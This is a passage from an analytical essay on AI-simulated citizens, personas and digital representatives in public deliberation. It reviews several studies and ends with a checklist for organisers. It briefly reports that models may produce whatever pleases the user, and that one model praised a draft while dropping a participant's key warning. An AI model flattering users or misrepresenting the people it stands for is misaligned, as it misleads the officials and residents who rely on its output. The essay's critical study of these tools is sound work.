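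Training facilitators on simulated groups is the better of the two main uses that Rountree and Gastil propose, because nobody would mistake the transcript for public opinion and a trainee's errors would hurt no one. The simulation still has to present the difficulties of a real group. The agents in Flechtner's benchmark rarely challenged one another, and a trainee who practised on groups like that would learn little about handling conflict. Praise from simulated participants would also be weak evidence of skill, since Rountree and Gastil warn that models may produce whatever pleases the user. A fairer test would be to assign trainees at random to simulations or to role-play with colleagues, then have each run a real group whose members rate them.

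*Agora* (2026) describes a related tool that uses AI personas "grounded in human voice" to teach citizens how to find consensus. Researchers could run the same kind of test on it, using real disagreements.

### Urgent advice without a panel

The other use is advice in an emergency. Oregon's citizens' assembly on recovery from COVID-19 met in July and August 2020, which was quick for an assembly but too late to prevent the main conflicts. Rountree and Gastil imagine a health official in New Zealand who prepares for the next pandemic by testing simulations. When a new virus appears, the official adds the details and gets a simulated deliberation on quarantine, travel and vaccination within minutes. A model writes a five-page summary, the official edits it for an hour, and communities that have agreed to give quick feedback comment on it within 72 hours.

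No human panel will meet in this case. If the simulation only has to support the official's judgement, the plan meets the condition even when nobody comments, because a human still makes the decision. But the official would have decided with or without a panel. A panel would have added the judgement of people outside the government, and here that can come only from the communities that reply. If they do reply, the simulation has served as a discussion paper. If a community has nobody free to read the transcript that week, the only views presented as its own are those the model wrote. In an emergency, the communities under most pressure are probably the least likely to reply.

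The summary may also influence what communities write in their replies. If it contains five pages on quarantine and travel, they may comment on those topics and not mention their main worry, which might be that no bus goes to the testing centre. The official could ask an open question first and send the summary afterwards. The ministry could also test whether the summary helps at all by running a drill before any emergency. It would send the summary to half the communities and only the open question to the other half, then count the concerns from each group that were new to it.

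Rountree and Gastil expect early trials to "build confidence in the richness of simulated discussions". But a model can write a rich discussion that doesn't resemble what the communities would say, so the trials should increase confidence only if someone compares the simulated discussions with what those communities actually say.

Elsewhere in the essay, Rountree and Gastil drop this condition. They oppose using AI instead of engaging real people, yet they also write that local governments short of money may use simulations "in lieu of advisory minipublics", their term for panels such as citizens' assemblies. The transport official's council is one such government. It could reasonably use a simulated discussion as an internal briefing, but the simulation would not be supporting any public deliberation.

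### An AI voice for people who are missing

Rountree and Gastil would also allow simulated voices in human groups when the stakes are low, as long as organisers don't use them as an excuse not to recruit marginalised people. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tried this at a three-day assembly of 19 students on how their university should meet its climate goals. The students signed up themselves instead of being chosen by lottery, and they already cared about sustainability. The assembly included no university staff or local business owners, which made it a good place to test a tool meant to represent missing perspectives.

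The students worked in groups of four or five to draft questions for a panel of experts. GPT-4o received a live transcript of each group's discussion and invented three people the university's policies might affect, including at least one with little interest in sustainability. Each had a name, a biography, an income and a political leaning. The students chose one, read the objections and points missing from the discussion that the model had written for that person, and discussed whether to take them up. The model could also suggest a question for the experts.

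The students agreed strongly that the tool had sparked discussion of missing perspectives (an average of 6.16, apparently out of 7). Some groups adopted questions clearly based on the model's suggestions, about what the policies would cost small businesses. They dropped most of the other suggested questions, and some students found them too general. The prompt may be partly to blame, since it included an instruction to keep questions "relatively general, not too specific to the background of the stakeholder".

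One student raised a more serious objection, fearing that the tool would become a "poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". This student wanted it to raise missing points without presenting them as a person's views. Others liked the biographies because they made a concern feel real.

The study had no comparison group, so a facilitator who asked "Who isn't here, and what would they say?" might have done as well. Afterwards, the students reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them, but they had also spent the day talking to one another, which may explain the change. Fulay and Roy did not ask any business owners or staff whether the personas represented them. One student wanted to hear from the simulated business owner because it seemed to represent "people like my mom", but the group could have asked the student's mother directly.

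For *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues sorted the answers of more than 12,000 people in a Dutch climate consultation into clusters and used a model to turn each cluster into a persona. Four groups of four master's students then each held two 15-minute text chats, one about requiring homeowners to improve their homes' energy performance and one about expanding offshore wind power. Every two and a half minutes, the chat paused for a message from the AI. In one chat, each message introduced a persona missing from the discussion, with counterarguments and evidence. In the other, each message summarised the discussion, pointed out common ground and suggested a way forward, also with evidence.

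With the personas, fewer students moved further in the direction their group already leaned, and most groups became more moderate. With the summaries, two of the four groups became more extreme. Students rated the personas higher for introducing persuasive arguments (5.17 against 3.98), but personas and summaries did not differ in their effect on respect or empathy. Students were generally more satisfied with the persona sessions, and the paper reports no objections from them.

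Xia and colleagues call these results descriptive, and four groups can't support a stronger claim. Every session included an AI, so the groups that received summaries might have become just as extreme without the summaries. The personas also came with counterarguments, which alone may have produced the whole effect. A third condition with the same counterarguments but no persona would settle this and also test the American student's suggestion.

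### Digital representatives

These personas stood for types of people, but Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) tried to represent particular individuals in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*. Using records from the Habermas Machine experiments, they trained two models on 1,828 participants' critiques of draft group statements. The models then wrote critiques in place of 462 other participants, based on the question, the person's own opinion and the draft. Each person's other contributions were still their own.

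On the researchers' definition, a representative does not have to use the person's words, but the process has to turn out equally well for that person. If ω is the final group statement and *g*(ω) is how much the person agrees with it, then on average

$$E[g(\omega) \mid \text{model's critique}] = E[g(\omega) \mid \text{person's own critique}]$$

The trained models came close to this, and models without that training did clearly worse. However, another model estimated the agreement. Nobody asked the 462 people whether they accepted the critiques written for them, so the study could not record any objections. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement would be the firmest test.

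This definition also gives even a useless representative a perfect score if the system that writes the group statement ignores the person represented, because the statement comes out the same whatever the representative writes. Jarrett and colleagues similarly noticed that the system tended to disregard unusual critiques. When they replaced only one person's critique, the choice of model to write the replacement made little difference to an AI judge. The people who are easiest to represent by this standard may be those the process already neglects.

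One participant supported a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model kept the warning. The smaller model produced a fluent response that agreed with the draft and said it "captures the nuances of the issue well", but left out the warning, which was the participant's main point. Jarrett and colleagues intend their models for testing decision procedures before use, not as substitutes for human accountability.

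*AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) suggests how people might react to a digital stand-in. Participants gave their views in an AI interview, and avatars presented those views for them. They felt more heard, but some doubted that anyone would look at their avatars, and their feedback showed that they lacked a way to repeal or reform decisions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) contrasts AI politicians, such as an "AI mayor" in a Tokyo suburb whose support fell in later elections, with personal agents that each citizen controls. Citizens can correct their own agent if they dislike what it writes, but no particular person controls a persona that represents all care workers.

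### What a panel does besides write a report

Most tests so far compare texts or opinions, but defenders of citizens' assemblies also value them for other reasons. Residents have a chance of being chosen by lottery. Councillors and neighbours can question the members about their recommendations. The members have to live with the results, and they learn by taking part.

Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) list seven capacities that members of citizens' assemblies exercise, including examining their own views, listening, tolerating conflict and guiding a discussion. Their paper, *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, comes from DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes these assemblies. They write that a simulated population "learns nothing, listens to no one". They also doubt that AI-written testimony could have had the same effect as the testimony Ireland's assembly heard from people whose lives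 the abortion laws had affected.

One proposed test of an AI tool is whether people keep the relevant skill when the tool is taken away. By this test, transcription and translation do almost no harm. An AI-drafted summary that members then correct does a little harm but may be worth it, as at a 40-person assembly in Luxembourg that worked in seven languages. Having AI interpret the discussion for members removes the activity that the assembly exists to provide.

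The argument is plausible, but most of it is not yet based on measurement. Chwalisz and colleagues say they often have to infer a tool's likely effect, and they leave how to measure the seven capacities to future research. One of them co-founded Dembrane, whose software produced the summaries in Luxembourg, so their use of it as a good example needs independent support.

The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, reaches a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*. It warns governments against treating simulations as "a surrogate for their duty to involve citizens". It says simulated citizens might be useful in specific cases, such as representing future generations in long-term policy. This exception makes sense because future generations cannot take part themselves, but that also means nobody can check whether a simulation represents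 them well.

### If the simulation were perfect

Suppose a simulation always gave the same recommendation as a real panel, for the same reasons. All the objections about bias, missing diversity and wrong predictions would disappear. The other reasons for having a panel would survive only in part:

| Feature of a panel | What a perfect simulation would also supply | What it would not supply |
|---|---|---|
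| Members come from the public by lottery | The view of a representative group | A chance for residents to take part |
| People can question the members | The answers members would give | Someone who owes the public an answer |
| Members bear the consequences | The care this makes them take | A say for people who live with the result |
| Members learn | The opinions they would reach | The learning |

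The items in the last column differ in importance. Voters cannot remove assembly members, so members are less answerable to the public than councillors are. The learning is real but reaches few people. If a city of 300,000 held a new 100-member assembly every year for 50 years, fewer than 2% of its residents would have served. Chwalisz and colleagues accept that the benefits to society depend on many people practising often, in workplaces and schools as well as assemblies.

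Having a say in the decision seems to be the strongest of the four, because it does not depend on the panel reaching a better result. People can reasonably want to help make a decision even if a machine could predict what they would decide. Residents lose less if an elected council treats the simulation as advice than if it cancels an assembly because of it.

In practice, nobody could know a simulation was perfect without running real panels to compare it with. Residents who lost out would have good reason to ask for that comparison on their own issue.

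### Costly and imperfect panels

Defenders of simulation can reply that real panels do not live up to this description either. Lotteries don't produce a perfect cross-section because people can decline, as most of those interviewed for the Korean reactor panel did. Chwalisz and colleagues agree that deliberative assemblies are slow, expensive and hard to expand, and governments and other organisations have held just over 1,000 of them worldwide. For most council decisions, the realistic alternative to a simulation is no panel. The OECD adds that if governments avoid AI, those short of money may drop a participation process that AI could have made affordable.

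This is a good argument against banning simulations, and for using them to look for arguments when nobody else would. It doesn't justify presenting the result as what residents think, because the absence of a panel doesn't make the simulation more accurate. If a simulation is available for a few pounds, a finance officer might also cut an assembly that the council would otherwise have funded, and Fulay and Roy warn that organisations may put less effort into recruiting different people. The comparison should also include cheap human options, such as an evening with twelve residents or a morning of phone calls.

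### Tool or participant

Flechtner distinguishes two roles for AI. A tool helps people reason while they keep the authority to decide what counts as a good reason. An "epistemic agent" is a participant whose contributions the group treats as reasoning that counts in its own right. The same sentence can play either role, depending on how people use it. If a model writes that the charge would hurt care workers and someone offers to ask the hospital, the group is using the model as a tool. If the minutes record, on the strength of that sentence, that care workers oppose the charge, the group is treating the model as a participant.

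Flechtner accepts using AI for translation, logistics, moderation, combining information and asking questions that prompt people to reflect. He places the work of Fulay and Roy, Jarrett and colleagues, and Rountree and Gastil among projects that implicitly treat models as agents. This is partly unfair, because all three say that AI should not replace people, and a persona can remind students that small businesses exist even though it does not weigh costs as an owner would. But a name, a life story and first-person text do encourage students to treat the output as testimony.

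Flechtner suggests watching for people who argue with the model or try to convince it, as a warning sign. This seems unreliable. A councillor may argue with a chatbot to rehearse for a debate and give its answers no weight, while an official who pastes its summary into a council paper without arguing gives it a great deal. It would be more revealing to ask what someone has to do to set the output aside. The model is working as a tool if they can just ignore its output, but it has become a participant if they have to give a reason or outvote it.

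### A check for organisers

An organiser can turn the distinction into four questions:

1. What role does the proposal claim for the AI?
2. Which human benchmark tests it in that role?
3. What must the organiser disclose?
4. Who can contest the output, and what happens if they do?

How an AI representative should be tested depends on its role. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) points out that researchers usually test AI representatives as delegates, by how well they match people's stated preferences. A trustee would instead act in people's best interests, even against their present wishes, which is much harder to test.

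| Claimed role | Human benchmark |
|---|---|
| Training facilitators | How trainees do with real groups, compared with trainees who practised by role-play |
| Raising missing points | The points that absent people raise when someone asks them |
| Voting as a delegate | The votes of the people represented |
| Deciding as a trustee | None that all sides would accept on a contested question |
| Standing in for a panel | A real panel on a similar question, with opinions recorded at each stage |

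The claim should also specify who is represented. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) asks participants separately how much they trust AI agents to represent individuals, communities and organisations. Good evidence about one does not automatically apply to the others.

Rountree and Gastil propose that organisers disclose the software, its training data, the prompts, the number of runs and how the output influences the decision. The number of runs matters because someone could run a simulation several times and publish only a favourable transcript. If a simulated panel supports the congestion charge in 40% of runs, five runs have a 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92% chance of producing at least one transcript in favour.

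Suppose the official invites 20 residents to an evening workshop on the charge. Care workers on the night shift can't come, so a contractor offers an AI care worker called Maria to join the discussion and vote at the end. The check has to cover the AI's roles in the discussion and the vote separately.

The official could test whether the persona raises the right points by interviewing 15 local care workers before showing them anything the model wrote. She would then count the points they share with the model, the ones it missed and the ones it made up. She should also test a plain list of objections from the same model in the same way, to see whether the persona adds anything. Maria's vote is easier to rule out. If nine of the 15 oppose the charge and six support it because they live on the main roads, one vote can't represent them.

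The workshop papers and the minutes would have to state that a model wrote Maria's contributions and that no care worker took part through it. The residents could challenge what the model wrote, but they may know no more than it does about night shifts. Care workers should therefore be able to contest the text too, by crossing out or adding points before the workshop, and their corrections should be printed alongside the original.

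Under this check, the official could use a corrected list of points, but not the vote and probably not the name. By then she would also have spoken to 15 care workers. One of them might be able to join by phone during a break, and others might let her read out what they told her. The model would have been most useful before the interviews, when she was deciding what to ask.
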